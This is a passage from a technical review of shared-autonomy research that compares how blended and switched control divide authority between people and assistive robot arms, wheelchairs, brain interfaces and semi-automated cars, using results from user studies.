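The second study had a harder, more realistic task. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a robot arm sold as an assistive device to position a fork over one of three bites of food. The analysis included 22 of them. Their joystick had two axes, so they had to switch between three modes. Each person made five attempts with each of four methods, in varying order and without an explanation of the methods. The table shows how hindsight optimization compared with the other three, counting only statistically significant differences.

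| Measure | Against direct control | Against blending | Against full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked up the intended bite | more often | more often | no clear difference |
| Time | shorter | shorter | longer |
| Changes of joystick mode | fewer | fewer | no clear difference |
| Joystick movement | less | less | more |
| Feeling of control | weaker | weaker | stronger |
| Preference ranking | no clear difference | higher | no clear difference |

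Eight of the 22 participants never changed mode with hindsight optimization. Full autonomy was the fastest method, but it chose which bite to pick up, and one participant complained that it ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

In this study, blending was no better than direct control on success, time or mode changes, and it received the lowest average ranking. This was mainly because it gave little help and gave it late. For 69% of the time, its confidence was too low for it to help, and the first help came after 29.4 seconds on average. By then the person had already done the hardest part, which was turning the fork to point downwards. The study is therefore good evidence against waiting for high confidence before helping, but weaker evidence against a rule such as SAPS's Blending, which mixes the commands as soon as the person pushes.

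The study also offers some evidence on whether people can tell their own motion from the robot's. After failures under full autonomy, five of eight people blamed the algorithm. Under direct control, only two of 19 commented on their own performance, and others blamed the joystick, the view or the system. With the two shared methods, people did not blame the system even for alignment mistakes the algorithm had made. That may make an assistant more pleasant to use, but a person who doesn't notice that the robot caused an error will find it harder to correct.

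### Stuck at the wrong object

Hindsight optimization can also be wrong with high confidence. In the feeding study, the camera sometimes slightly misjudged the position of a bite. When a person nudged the fork to the right place, the robot kept moving it back. Some people managed to correct it anyway. Javdani and colleagues suggest reducing the help when the software detects this kind of struggle.

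The search program in *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* found a more surprising failure in the same method. Two bottles stood one behind the other, and the simulated user steered almost perfectly towards the far one. The robot reached the near bottle on the way and stayed there until time ran out at ten seconds.

The cost function was partly responsible. Cost falls close to an object, so when the hand was near the first bottle, the belief shifted towards that bottle as the goal. The simulated user's pushes also became weaker as the hand approached each point on the planned path, so the robot's pull towards the near bottle cancelled them. Removing the drop in cost near objects fixed the failure. Pushing the joystick as far as it would go also fixed it, so a real person could have got free, but only by pushing hard against the robot.

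In the obstacle test, however, hindsight optimization avoided the collisions that blending caused. It used the person's input only as evidence of what they wanted, and the robot's own policy determined the motion. The version in the user studies lacked this protection because it added the person's command to the robot's and left obstacles out of its cost function.

### What a ramped switch shares

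*Breaking the Human-Robot Deadlock* extends Trautman's criticism to nearly every way of dividing work between people and machines, including methods that change authority in discrete steps. An abrupt switch can't average two safe paths into a collision, but it ignores whatever the controller not in charge knows. Adding a ramp to the switch brings averaging back while the ramp lasts.

In the jug example, the hand is 16 centimetres away when the person takes over. With an immediate switch, the hand is 12 centimetres to the left when it draws level with the jug, so it passes safely. With a ramp of three steps, or 0.2 seconds, in which α is 0.67, 0.33 and then 0, the hand is only 6 centimetres to the left and hits the jug. If the jug is 40 centimetres away, the hand clears it easily even with a half-second ramp. Blending therefore does the most harm in late, urgent corrections.

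Ramping authority over to the person reduces cancellation to a delay. When two full commands oppose each other, the hand stops for an instant halfway through the ramp and then goes the person's way. The delay can still keep people who steer in short taps from taking control, because each tap starts a new ramp. If that ramp lasts 2 seconds and starts from α = 1, half-second taps never bring α below 0.75, so the person never gets more than a quarter of the authority. Continuing the ramp from its last value would help only if α did not climb back between taps.

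A ramp also makes it unclear which mode is on. If the light on the joystick changes to "manual" as soon as the person pushes, it is wrong until the ramp ends. If it changes at the end, the person may think the push had no effect.

Resistance from a confidently wrong policy mostly disappears if the person triggers the ramp and a timer runs it, because the policy can then slow the correction but can't prevent it. The resistance returns if the transition depends on the robot's own judgement, as in the adaptive rule that Shehmar and colleagues tested.

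The delay helps when a driver takes over by mistake. Trautman describes a driver who looks up from a book, wrongly believes the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. An immediate switch gives that driver full control. With a 2-second ramp, the driver has only about an eighth of the authority after a quarter of a second, and the car mostly keeps to its lane. But a driver who reacts to a real obstacle that the car has missed also has only about an eighth of the authority at that point.

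## Trials with robot arms and assistive devices

Calculation can show how far a command jumps or where a blend stalls, but not how much either matters to a person doing a task. Two studies from 2026 test this most directly, because the same people used switched and blended rules on the same tasks. In the SAPS study by Zhou and colleagues, people completed tasks with a policy's help, while in the BlenDAgger study by Smith and colleagues, they corrected policies to produce data for retraining them. Both come from Carnegie Mellon University and share an author, so they are not fully independent.

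### Three rules on the same tasks

Fourteen able-bodied people aged 18 to 37 used a gamepad in the SAPS user study. In simulation, they put cups onto plates and objects into drawers. On the real arm, they stacked cups and took a pen out of a cup while watching through a webcam, as if controlling the arm from another room. One person missed the real-arm tasks because of a hardware problem. Each person did every task three times by manual control and three times under each arbitration rule. Zhou and colleagues balanced the order and did not tell people which rule was active.

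| | Policy alone | Manual control | Takeover | Blending (α = 0.5) | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success, simulation | 8.3% | 44.0% | 65.5% | 44.0% | 75.0% |
| Success, real arm | 8.3% | 34.5% | 77.4% | 64.3% | 67.2% |
| Mean time of successful trials, simulation | 13.3 s | 23.2 s | 21.4 s | 17.8 s | 20.3 s |
| Mean time of successful trials, real arm | 44.8 s | 42.4 s | 37.8 s | 34.4 s | 36.1 s |
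| Time with human input, simulation | 0% | 100% | 32.2% | 46.5% | 42.9% |
| Time with human input, real arm | 0% | 100% | 44.3% | 45.4% | 43.0% |
| Workload, real arm (0 to 100) | – | 53.8 | 36.2 | 38.5 | 41.2 |

Because the policy alone nearly always failed, the study mainly measures how well each rule lets a person correct its errors. On the real arm, all three rules had significantly higher success rates than manual control. In simulation, only Cosine did, and Takeover narrowly missed significance (p = 0.067).

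The switched rule, Takeover, came first on the real arm and second in simulation. The published tests compare each rule only with manual control. With about 80 trials per rule, and assuming the trials are independent, the standard error of a difference between two rules is roughly 7 percentage points. Takeover led Cosine by 10 points on the real arm, and Cosine led Takeover by 9.5 points in simulation. Both leads are within one and a half standard errors, so either could easily be due to chance. Takeover's 21.5-point lead over the fixed blend in simulation is nearly three standard errors, the clearest difference between switching and blending in the study. The cancellation described earlier probably explains it.

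The participants' rankings were similarly mixed. In simulation, seven of the 14 ranked Cosine first and six ranked Takeover first. On the real arm, Takeover received six of the 13 first-place votes, Blending four, Cosine three and manual control none. Hiding the active rule kept participants from favouring the one they expected to work, but it also kept them from adapting to a rule they understood, as the owner of a real device could.

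Zhou and colleagues report no measure of command jumps, so we can't tell directly from their study whether abruptness mattered. They ended a real-arm trial as soon as an object fell over, so a jolt that toppled a cup would have made the trial a failure. Takeover, the rule with the largest jumps, still had the highest success rate. Jolts therefore probably did not decide many trials. However, neither real task involved anything that could spill, and people watching through a webcam could not feel the arm jerk.

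### Experienced operators

The assistance saved skilled operators time but did not raise their success rate. On ten simulated tasks with altered objects or goals, the policy alone succeeded in 15.0% of trials, an expert using manual control succeeded in 98.8%, and the same expert using the three rules succeeded in 92.6% to 97.4%. Successful trials took an average of 46.0 seconds with manual control and 11.1 to 13.2 seconds with the rules. With the rules, the expert gave input on only 10.8% to 30.0% of the steps.

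On the real arm, the expert worked in the same room and could judge depth directly. Under these conditions, manual control succeeded every time at moving a marker, closing a drawer and opening a cabinet, while Cosine averaged 98.3% success and Blending 93.3%. Both were significantly faster than manual control for the marker, but not for the drawer or the cabinet. Zhou and colleagues used only two experts in all these additional tests, so the results are better evidence of what practised users can do with the system than of what a typical user would achieve.

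The man with quadriplegia who used SAPS at home was also an expert. He ranked manual control first in both settings, even though the rules cut his task time by 16.9% in simulation and 15.5% on the real arm compared with manual control. They also raised his success rate by 8.3% in simulation but left it unchanged on the real arm.

| His workload rating (0 to 100) | Manual control | Takeover | Blending | Cosine |
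|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 39.2 | 25.0 | 68.3 | 28.3 |
| Real arm | 27.5 | 36.7 | 44.2 | 40.0 |

The fixed blend was the most tiring method for him in both settings. On the real arm, he found manual control about half as demanding as the 13 able-bodied participants did, so the software had less workload to reduce. Zhou and colleagues did not train him on the rules or tell him which one was active, and they suggest that practice might reduce the workload. A single case can show that people do not always prefer the method with which they perform better, but not how often this happens.

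### Corrections as training data

In the other study, Smith and colleagues compared blended corrections with corrections made under HG-DAgger, the human-gated training described earlier, in which the person has full control. They ran five rounds of corrections and retraining for each method.

The blended method sets α from the agreement between the commands, the familiarity of the scene and the strength of the push, as described earlier. The full formula for its target is:

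target α = f(S) × f(C), where f(w) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(w − M − 0.5)))

S is the cosine of the angle between the two commands, M is the size of the person's push, up to 1, and C is the policy's confidence. To estimate C, the software measures the distance from its internal representation of the current camera images to the tenth-nearest one from the training data. In the earlier example, a push at a fifth of full strength in the policy's direction gave a target α of 0.91 in a familiar scene, where C = 1. If the scene is unfamiliar and C falls to 0.5, the same push gives a target of 0.11, so the person gets most of the control even though the two commands agree.

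The researchers tested the method on two real tasks with a six-joint arm. One was to open a cupboard, put a can inside and close the door. The other was to scoop almonds into a bag without spilling any. They trained the starting policies on 45 demonstrations per task, collected 15 episodes in each round of corrections, and tested each retrained policy 20 times.

After the last round, the policy trained on blended corrections succeeded in 10 of 20 almond trials (50%), compared with 3 (15%) for full control, and in 14 of 20 cupboard trials (70%), compared with 8 (40%). Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values of about 0.04 for the almonds and 0.11 for the cupboard, so neither gap is conclusive alone. But the blended method was ahead in every round on both tasks, and it also did better on two of three simulated tasks. On the third, a simple pick-and-place task, both methods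 levelled off at about 90%.

The two demonstrators who gave these corrections had co-written the paper and knew which method they were using. They intervened for about as long and pushed about as hard with both methods, which makes it less likely that they tried harder with their own. To check further, the researchers recruited 14 novices. Policies trained on the novices' blended corrections did better than those trained on their full-control corrections in three of four comparisons, though the gains were smaller than with expert data. On the almond task, the novices' full-control corrections reduced the policy's success to zero.

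These success rates are for policies working alone after retraining. They are evidence that blended corrections can be better training data, perhaps because the arm stays closer to movements the policy has already learned. They don't show that a person completes a task better with blended control.

### Smaller jumps that people did not feel

In the same experiment, Smith and colleagues measured the jumps, which the SAPS study did not, by recording how much the executed command changed between consecutive steps at the beginning and end of each correction. The change was 57% smaller with blending, although both methods smoothed α at the start.

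The jump formula predicts a reduction of about this size. The smoothing described earlier lowers α from 1 to 0.5 in the first step of a full-control takeover, so half the disagreement reaches the arm at once. In a blended correction with a target of α = 0.5, the experts' average during corrections, the first step lowers α only to 0.75. A quarter of the disagreement then reaches the arm, so the jump is half as large for the same disagreement. The comparison is less clear at the end of a correction, because the researchers describe smoothing the full-control method only at the start.

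The novices did not notice the difference. Each of them used both methods on one of the two real tasks and then rated how smoothly the robot seemed to move. The Bayes factor was 0.26, meaning that the ratings were nearly four times as likely if the two methods felt the same as if they felt different. The arm's mass and lower-level controllers may have absorbed most of a jump that was already spread over several steps. A comparison with an unsmoothed switch might have given a different result.

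Blending did help the novices finish successful trials sooner and intervene for fewer steps (Bayes factors of 13.3 and 20.5 in favour of a difference, respectively). The evidence on workload was inconclusive.

### How quickly control comes back

A smaller jump usually means a slower response to the person. Smith and colleagues measured this delay on a simulated coffee-making task as the median time from the start of a correction until the arm's command was within 20% of the person's commanded direction and speed. They also removed parts of their formula to see what each contributed.

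| Rule during a correction | Time to regain control | Policy's success after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | 0.15 s | 5% |
| Full blending formula | 0.20 s | 27% |
| Without the confidence term | 0.28 s | 16% |
| Without the agreement term | 0.20 s | 22% |
| Without the push-strength term | 0.20 s | 17% |
| Agreement only | 0.85 s | 18% |
| Push strength only | 1.02 s | 11% |
| Fixed blend (α = 0.5) | 1.15 s | 15% |

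The full formula is only 0.05 seconds slower than switching, while the fixed blend is one second slower. With a fixed blend, the arm can't match the person's command until the policy's command has moved close to it. At 30 centimetres a second, the hand travels about 35 centimetres in the 1.15 seconds the fixed blend takes, and 6 centimetres in the 0.20 seconds the full formula takes.

After three rounds, every blended version, including the fixed blend, had trained a better policy than full control, though full control later reached 19%. The researchers conclude that blending itself produced most of the gain and that the details of the formula mainly help return control to the person quickly. That conclusion rests on one simulated task, but it fits the SAPS results, in which a fixed blend fell well behind when the person's and the policy's actions conflicted for a long time, while a blend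 that deferred to the person did not.

### People who set their own assistance

Both studies fixed the rules in advance. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let users adjust the blend. Thirteen uninjured people and four men with spinal cord injuries used a joystick to guide a robot arm to objects for grasping or scooping.

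Their system resembles the timid mode described earlier, with α rising linearly between two confidence thresholds and then staying at a cap. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.7 and a cap of 0.6, for example, α is 0.3 at a confidence of 0.45. If the person asks for "more", the operator lowers both thresholds by 0.1 and raises the cap by 0.1, and α at the same confidence becomes 0.49. If someone asks for more and then immediately for less, the adjustment size halves to keep the settings from swinging back and forth. People took about ten minutes on average to reach a setting they liked.

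Participants did not always choose the fastest setting. In seven of 34 rounds of tuning, the person's chosen setting was clearly slower than the maximum assistance, which they had already tried. In 14 rounds, the chosen setting required more changes of joystick mode than the maximum assistance did. When they tuned the system again for a second task, the injured men asked for more help on average, while the uninjured participants asked for less, even though their performance got worse.

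Gopinath and colleagues also found that the injured men were significantly slower than the others with manual control and with both preset levels of help, but not with their own settings. Four people are too few to show that the two groups had become equally fast. The finding about which settings people chose is stronger, because each person had tried the faster option and turned it down.

People who choose a slower setting may do so to keep a sense of agency, the feeling that their own actions cause what happens. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* describes a common theory in which people compare the result they expected from an action with the result they see, and feel less in control when the two clearly differ. In its experiment, 24 people guided a robot arm to objects at five levels of α, from 0 to 1, without knowing which level was active. Higher levels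 improved their performance but weakened their sense of agency.

One proposed measure, which software could compute while the arm is moving, is the angle between the person's command and the command that the arm executes. If the person's command and the autonomous controller's command are perpendicular and equally strong, the angle is 18 degrees at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. In a switched system it is zero whenever the person has control, which may be part of the appeal of Takeover. The measure covers only moments when the person is giving a command, so it leaves out any discomfort at watching the arm move by itself. It is proposed as a measure of one component of agency, and software has not yet used it to adjust α.

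Participants could also use a dial to set α at any moment during a task. Earlier research had compared preset rules. In one trial, which the same paper summarises, people with spinal cord injuries used a robot arm for three weeks with either manual control or full autonomy. Full autonomy took significantly less effort, but manual control had the higher average satisfaction score at the end. Because this score came after three weeks of use, the preference is unlikely to be only a first reaction to an unfamiliar machine.

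### Choosing the joystick anyway

Ten power wheelchair users at the 2023 National Veterans Wheelchair Games showed the strongest preference for manual control. In *Exploring Control Authority Preferences in Robotic Arm Assistance for Power Wheelchair Users* (Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2024), participants used a robotic arm to dispense popcorn kernels, pour them into a jug and put on the lid. In one version, they moved the arm near an object and touched a screen to start an automatic routine for the delicate part. In the other, they controlled the arm entirely with a joystick.

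The task took an average of 328 seconds with the automatic routines and 940 seconds with the joystick, and the number of mode changes was 17 with the routines and 165 with the joystick. Nine of ten people grasped the lid on the first attempt with the routines, compared with three without them. Seven of the ten still preferred the joystick. The other three preferred a third arrangement, in which they could ask for help at any point and a researcher standing in for the software moved the arm.

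Seven people used help when it was available on request, for various reasons. Some could not see past the arm or judge distances, one was tired, one had tangled the arm up and one did not want to spill food. No single step of the task accounted for most of the requests, which would make it hard for a designer to decide in advance where the software should take charge. The wording also mattered to some participants, one of whom answered "I'm not a coward" when a researcher explained that they could say "robot takeover".

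These volunteers, who were attending a sports event, had much better use of their arms and hands than people who own robot arms. Their median score on a standard questionnaire was 83 out of 128, compared with 5 for current owners. Every participant also tried the automatic version first, so they had more practice by the time they used the joystick, which most of them preferred.

Styler and colleagues' later laboratory study, with the twelve wheelchair users mentioned earlier, kept that order, and preferences split almost evenly between the joystick and the automatic routines. The automatic routines roughly halved the median workload score, from 40.4 to 22.5 for getting a drink and from 50.4 to 24.6 for making popcorn. Participants opened a cabinet with the joystick in only 39% of trials, because the hand has to follow an arc and the joystick moves it along only two axes at a time. People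 who liked the joystick mentioned flexibility and mastery, and several tried to beat the automatic version's time. Those who preferred the automatic routines liked not having to plan every small movement.

The study also recorded failures when control passed between the person and the software. Twice, a participant grew impatient and interrupted the arm while it was still lining up with the microwave's button, so its push landed off-centre and the door opened only partway. In other trials, the software started its routine from wherever the person had left the arm, then approached a lid at a bad angle or planned a path that would have hit the table. These failures resemble the release problems described earlier, in which the controller that takes over starts from a situation it handles badly, and none of them came from a jolt.

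### Brain signals and delegated jobs

A brain interface gives a person much less control to begin with. In *Levels of shared autonomy in brain-robot interfaces*, Douglas, Di Vincenzo and colleagues (2026) tested 30 healthy adults in 15 pairs. Each pair used two simulated kitchen robots to serve themselves food and drink within ten minutes. An eye tracker followed each person's gaze, electrodes on the scalp detected which hand they were imagining moving, and they could cancel a wrong choice by clenching their jaw.

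At the lowest level of autonomy, people steered the robot around the kitchen with their eyes and chose each object and action. At the middle level, they looked at a landmark and the robot drove there by itself. At the highest level, they chose a meal and a drink, and the robot did the rest.

| | Lowest autonomy | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs that completed the task | 2 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 10 of 15 |
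| Average completion time | 483 s | 425 s | 151 s |
| Average time spent giving commands | 250 s | 143 s | 17 s |

Participants rated the highest level of autonomy the easiest to use and the least work, and generally preferred it. Positive feelings of agency tended to be stronger at the middle level than at the highest, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.065). The level of autonomy had no measurable effect on negative feelings such as helplessness.

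The small drop in success from the middle level to the highest was not significant either, and the interface probably explains it. The decoder identified the imagined hand correctly only 59% of the time in offline tests. At the highest level, a pair had to make four choices with it, and without corrections all four would be right only about 12% of the time. Pairs probably corrected many of the errors with the jaw clench, which the software recognised 96% of the time. At the middle level, people first picked objects by eye, so a decoding error could only select the wrong action for the right object. Douglas and colleagues therefore caution that their results apply to this combination of devices and do not rank levels of autonomy in general.

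At every level, the person chose a job and the robot did it, so the software never blended two movement commands. The study is therefore about how large a job to hand over in a switched system. All its participants could have fetched their own drinks, which may explain why they cared less about control than many wheelchair users did. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* reviews earlier systems in which a brain signal triggered a complete automatic movement. Users of those systems wanted to do more themselves, even though the systems could outperform direct control.

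### Wheelchairs

Several groups have also built shared control for the wheelchair itself, in which software can adjust the driver's command to avoid an obstacle. In *Collaborative Control for a Robotic Wheelchair*, Carlson and Demiris designed a system that predicts where the driver wants to go and changes the command only when necessary. They evaluated drivers' attention and workload as well as driving performance.

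The most direct comparisons of wheelchair control methods compare one kind of blending with another. *Probabilistic vs linear blending approaches to shared control for wheelchair driving* (2017) compares the common linear formula with a probabilistic method like Trautman's. Trautman worked on the problem with Ezeh, Carlson and colleagues. The thesis *Shared control for wheelchair interfaces* applies the probabilistic method to people who cannot use a joystick and instead drive with sensors in a headrest or by sipping and puffing on a tube.

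Probabilistic blending can help when a device offers few commands. Suppose a wheelchair driver wants to veer 10 degrees left through a doorway but can choose only "forward" or "turn", and chooses "forward". The common formula treats this as a request to go straight ahead and averages it with the planner's 10-degree heading, so at α = 0.5 the chair turns 5 degrees and may clip the door frame. The probabilistic method treats "forward" as a range of directions centred on straight ahead. If that range is wide and the planner is confident of the doorway, the most probable combined direction is close to 10 degrees.

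This argument is about how to blend, and comparing two blending methods can't show whether a driver would be better off with switched control. The stakes also differ from those of a task at a kitchen table, because the driver sits on the machine and feels every sudden change in its motion.

### When help leaves people feeling in control

Preferences differed widely between these trials, partly because users started with different levels of skill. The able-bodied people in the SAPS study struggled with manual control and none ranked it first on the real arm, while the man with quadriplegia managed it easily and ranked it first. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* reviews other research that shows a similar pattern. When a system responds with unpredictable delays, people feel more in control if assistance improves their results, even when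 they know they are getting help. The effect may disappear among people who already feel firmly in control without assistance. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because the wheelchair users at the Games were new to robot arms and still chose the joystick.

Understanding what the robot is trying to do may also help. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Autonomy Assisted by Impedance-Driven Anisotropic Guidance Field*, point out that a blended system keeps interpreting the person's input but gives the person little information in return. Their system keeps the blend and also changes how readily the arm moves in each direction. While the robot is unsure of the person's goal, it adds damping equal to

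d₁ − d₂ cos φ

where φ is the angle between the person's push and the robot's intended direction. With d₁ at 10 and d₂ at 6, the damping is 4 for a push in the robot's direction, 10 for a sideways push and 16 for a push against it. The arm feels light when the two agree and sluggish when they do not. Once the robot's confidence passes a threshold, it pulls actively towards its goal instead. In user studies covering three scenarios and two kinds of input device, people performed better and agreed with the robot more often than with manual control or ordinary blending.

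Under this formula, a person meets the most resistance when correcting a mistaken robot. The active pull makes this worse when the robot is wrong with high confidence.

The timing of help also affects agency. The prosthesis review describes a car-braking experiment in which the automation waited briefly after the hazard appeared before assisting. Drivers braked better than they did unaided and felt about as much in control. In a tapping task, help that arrived within the normal range of human reaction times made people faster without a significant loss of agency. A slightly late switch may therefore feel less like an interruption, if the task allows the delay.

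## Trials in driving, and rules for vehicles and aircraft

A person steering a robot arm usually watches it the whole time, but a driver whose car steers itself may be reading a message when the car signals the driver to take over. The command can jump during the takeover, as it can with a robot arm, and the driver may also not know what the car is heading towards.

In most cars the jump is the smaller problem, because the steering wheel is mechanically linked to the front wheels and the automation steers by turning it with a motor. A driver who takes hold of the wheel therefore starts at the current steering angle, much as an operator does with a motorised leader arm. Only the motor's torque disappears in one step. Suppose the motor is holding the wheel at 10 degrees in a bend, against 2 newton-metres of torque from the tyres, which tend to straighten it. If the motor switches off while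 the driver's hands are loose, the wheel starts to unwind and the car runs wide until the driver supplies those 2 newton-metres, which takes little strength but requires knowing about the bend.

Researchers describe this knowledge with two terms, situation awareness and mode awareness. De Winter and colleagues define situation awareness as noticing the things that matter on the road, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. In their example, a driver notices that a parked car's front wheel has turned, realises that the car may pull out, and gets ready to brake. Mode awareness means knowing which of the car's functions are on, and losing it leads to the mode confusion described earlier. Supervising automation can weaken both, but some studies found that motivated drivers noticed more with the automation on, probably because they had less to do with their hands.

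Drivers can get their hands back on the wheel long before they are steering well. *Highly Automated Driving* (van Dintel, 2019) reviews earlier simulator studies and reports that seven seconds' warning is usually considered enough for a safe takeover. But in one of those studies steering took six to nine seconds to settle, and in another it took up to 40.

### Obstacles that only one side can see

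*Who's the Boss?* (Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2020) tested how well a driver and an automated controller cover for each other's mistakes. Eleven people drove a simulated vehicle along a winding road at a constant 10 metres a second. Each run lasted about 90 seconds and had ten obstacles on the centre line, which came into view about 4 seconds ahead. Two of the ten were hidden from the driver and another two from the automation. Both could detect the other six. Participants knew that some obstacles would be hidden, but not which ones.

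Each person drove three runs with each of three arrangements, as well as three runs without any automation:

- In Autopilot, the automation steered until the driver pressed a button on the wheel. Another press gave control back.
- In Active Safety, the driver steered, and the automation took over when it predicted a collision. It switched off once the vehicle had passed the obstacle.
- In haptic shared control, the driver and the motor both turned the wheel throughout.

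| Obstacles hit | Autopilot | Active Safety | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible to both | 5 of 198 (2.5%) | 3 of 198 (1.5%) | 1 of 198 (0.5%) |
| Hidden from the driver | 4 of 66 (6.1%) | 19 of 66 (28.8%) | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Hidden from the automation | 1 of 66 (1.5%) | 0 of 66 (0%) | 2 of 66 (3.0%) |
| All | 10 of 330 (3.0%) | 22 of 330 (6.7%) | 6 of 330 (1.8%) |

Haptic shared control had the fewest hits, but the overall difference between the arrangements was not statistically significant (p = 0.40). The only clear difference was for obstacles the driver could not see, where Active Safety had significantly more hits than the other two.

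These drivers saw an empty road and felt the wheel turn by itself, and many held on to it. Active Safety was meant to switch all authority to the automation, but while the driver held the wheel the two torques still added, so control was physically blended. The earlier spring formula, in which α depends on relative stiffness, gives an idea of the result. The motor's main gain, which sets its stiffness, was 55 in Active Safety and 40 in haptic shared control. If a driver's arms were as stiff as the haptic motor, α would be 0.5 with haptic sharing and only 0.58 with Active Safety. If the driver tensed up to twice that stiffness, the Active Safety figure would fall to 0.41. The motor also had an integral term, which made it push harder the longer the wheel stayed off target, but this had little time to build up. Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a car without a mechanical link between the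 steering wheel and the road wheels would behave very differently, because the automation could steer without moving the driver's hands.

When the automation could not detect an obstacle, the problem was that the driver was unprepared. The researchers measured how far ahead of the obstacle the vehicle first moved more than a metre from the centre line, which they called the approach distance. They also measured how far it moved from the line while passing the obstacle. Both measures cover only obstacles that the vehicle avoided.

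| | Autopilot | Active Safety | Haptic shared control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach distance, hidden from the automation | 8.30 m | 11.00 m | 9.73 m |
| Approach distance, all obstacles | 10.39 m | 10.50 m | 11.25 m |
| Path deviation, hidden from the automation | 3.15 m | 2.69 m | 2.87 m |
| Path deviation, all obstacles | 2.63 m | 2.74 m | 2.48 m |

At 10 metres a second, Autopilot drivers moved aside 0.27 seconds later than Active Safety drivers when the automation was blind, and then swerved wider. The button transferred control at once, so the handover itself added little delay. Autopilot drivers first had to notice that the vehicle was not reacting and decide to press the button, whereas Active Safety drivers were already steering.

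With haptic sharing, automation that could not detect the obstacle steered for the centre line, where the obstacle stood, so the driver had to push against the motor to get round it. If the driver and motor were equally stiff, the driver would have to aim for twice the steering angle they wanted. A fixed blend causes the same cancellation with a joystick. Haptic sharing had the most hits in this case, although a difference of one or two obstacles in 66 is too small to mean much. Bhardwaj and colleagues suspect they made the motor too strong.

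The ranking therefore depends on who makes the mistakes. Without the obstacles hidden from the driver, Active Safety would rise from last place to a tie with haptic sharing, at three hits in 264 each, while Autopilot had six. The test used equal numbers of both kinds of mistake, and far more than a real road would have. Two in five obstacles were hidden from either the driver or the automation, and the participants expected them. Drivers who have seen no failure for months would probably respond more slowly.

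Sharing control also caused errors. Drivers steering alone hit none of the 264 obstacles they could see, and the automation alone hit none of 24. Together they hit nine of the 594 obstacles that both could see.

### Help that continues after the takeover

Van Dintel compared an instant transfer of control with one in which the automation keeps helping the driver to steer. Thirty people played Angry Birds on a touchscreen in a moving-base simulator while the car drove itself along a motorway at 100 kilometres an hour. When a stationary car appeared in their lane, the system beeped and flashed an icon 5 or 7 seconds before they would reach it, and they had to take over and change lanes. Each person did this ten times with each method.

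The driver took over by applying more than 2 newton-metres of torque to the steering wheel or by pressing the brake. With the instant transfer, the automation then stopped steering. With the other method, it switched to a cooperative state, in which the motor kept guiding the wheel with forces that the driver could override. The driver could stay in this state, switch it off or return to automated driving.

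The software inferred that the driver wanted to change lanes if the car, on its present course, would cross a lane marking in less than 4 seconds, or 12 seconds with the indicator on. It then moved its target to the centre of the next lane. In an early version, when a driver gave up a lane change halfway, a small break in the planned path caused a large jump in the force on the wheel. Van Dintel replaced that path with a filtered one that remained smooth.

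The cooperative state had no significant effect on how quickly drivers reacted. With 5 seconds' warning they responded after 1.98 seconds on average, compared with 2.07 for the instant transfer, and with 7 seconds' warning the figures were 2.69 and 2.55. This is what one would expect, because the two methods were identical until the driver acted. After that, they differed in several ways:

| Measure | Cooperative state, compared with instant transfer | Significance |
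|---|---|---|
| Variation in lane position | smaller | p < 0.01 |
| Time left before a collision when the car's path became clear | longer | p < 0.01 |
| Peak sideways acceleration | lower | p < 0.05 |
| Gap to the stationary car when passing | smaller | p < 0.01 |
| Rated usefulness | no clear difference | p = 0.095 |
| Rated satisfaction | no clear difference | p = 0.85 |

The steadier lane position is partly a product of the design, because Van Dintel measured the variation around each driver's average path while the motor pulled every lane change towards the same 4-second path. That fixed duration probably explains the smaller gap. After a 5-second warning and a 2-second reaction, the driver had about 3 seconds left, so the motor was still guiding the car through the lane change when the car reached the obstacle. Drivers wanted to turn more sharply than the motor was steering, and the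 opposing torques were significantly greater with the shorter warning.

Drivers hit the stationary car four times with the instant transfer and once with the cooperative state. In each case the driver had reacted too late, and the methods differed only after a reaction, so the count is poor evidence for either method. The analysis replaced the data from the five collisions with each driver's average from other takeovers, which removed the worst cases from the results. A fault also delayed the warning in 45 of the 150 takeovers that should have had 7 seconds' notice with the instant transfer, and van Dintel counted these with the 5-second cases. Van Dintel, Petermeijer and colleagues later published the comparison in *SAE Level-3 Automation* (2021).

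### Sharing the brake as well

A fixed blend after a takeover can also affect braking. *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, by Zhou, Chai and colleagues, a team unconnected with SAPS, tested 32 people as they followed a car through a simulated city. The automation asked the driver to take over, and the car in front braked as hard as it could, either at the same moment or one second later. Drivers received either full control or, with α fixed at 0.5, half of it. The other half came from a recording of an experienced driver on the same route.

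With shared control, drivers kept a longer minimum time to collision, both with the extra second (p = 0.024) and without it (p = 0.044). They generally braked later, perhaps because they were relying on the help. In the more urgent case, 26 drivers improved their minimum time to collision by more than 0.2 seconds, five stayed about the same and one did worse. Yet the researchers report that several drivers crashed with shared control in this case. They attribute the poor results to mental overload, but this explanation is based only on the driver who did worse and also reported a much higher workload.

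A fixed blend can weaken an emergency stop. Suppose both cars are travelling at 50 kilometres an hour and can brake at 9.8 metres per second squared. The car in front stops in about 10 metres. If the driver behind brakes fully while the recorded driver is not braking, the blend delivers half the braking and the car needs about 20 metres. The recorded driver also remained available after what the experiment called a sensor failure, whereas a real car that had lost its sensors might have no useful command to add.

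### The Delft debate

Three researchers with links to Delft University of Technology debated these choices in front of their students for about ten years, then published the debate (de Winter and colleagues). Abbink argues for haptic shared control for as long as the driver remains responsible for the car, while de Winter argues for switching.

Abbink accepts that switching works in airliners, but attributes this to the conditions there. Airlines select and train their pilots, who work in pairs, have checklists and air traffic control to help them, and usually have time to think, whereas a driver may have only a second or two. With haptic sharing, the driver feels what the automation is doing and can correct it without turning it off. Abbink cites a simulator study in which the automation failed without warning just before a bend. The drivers who were sharing the wheel stayed on the road,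 while all of those who had left the steering to the automation ran off it.

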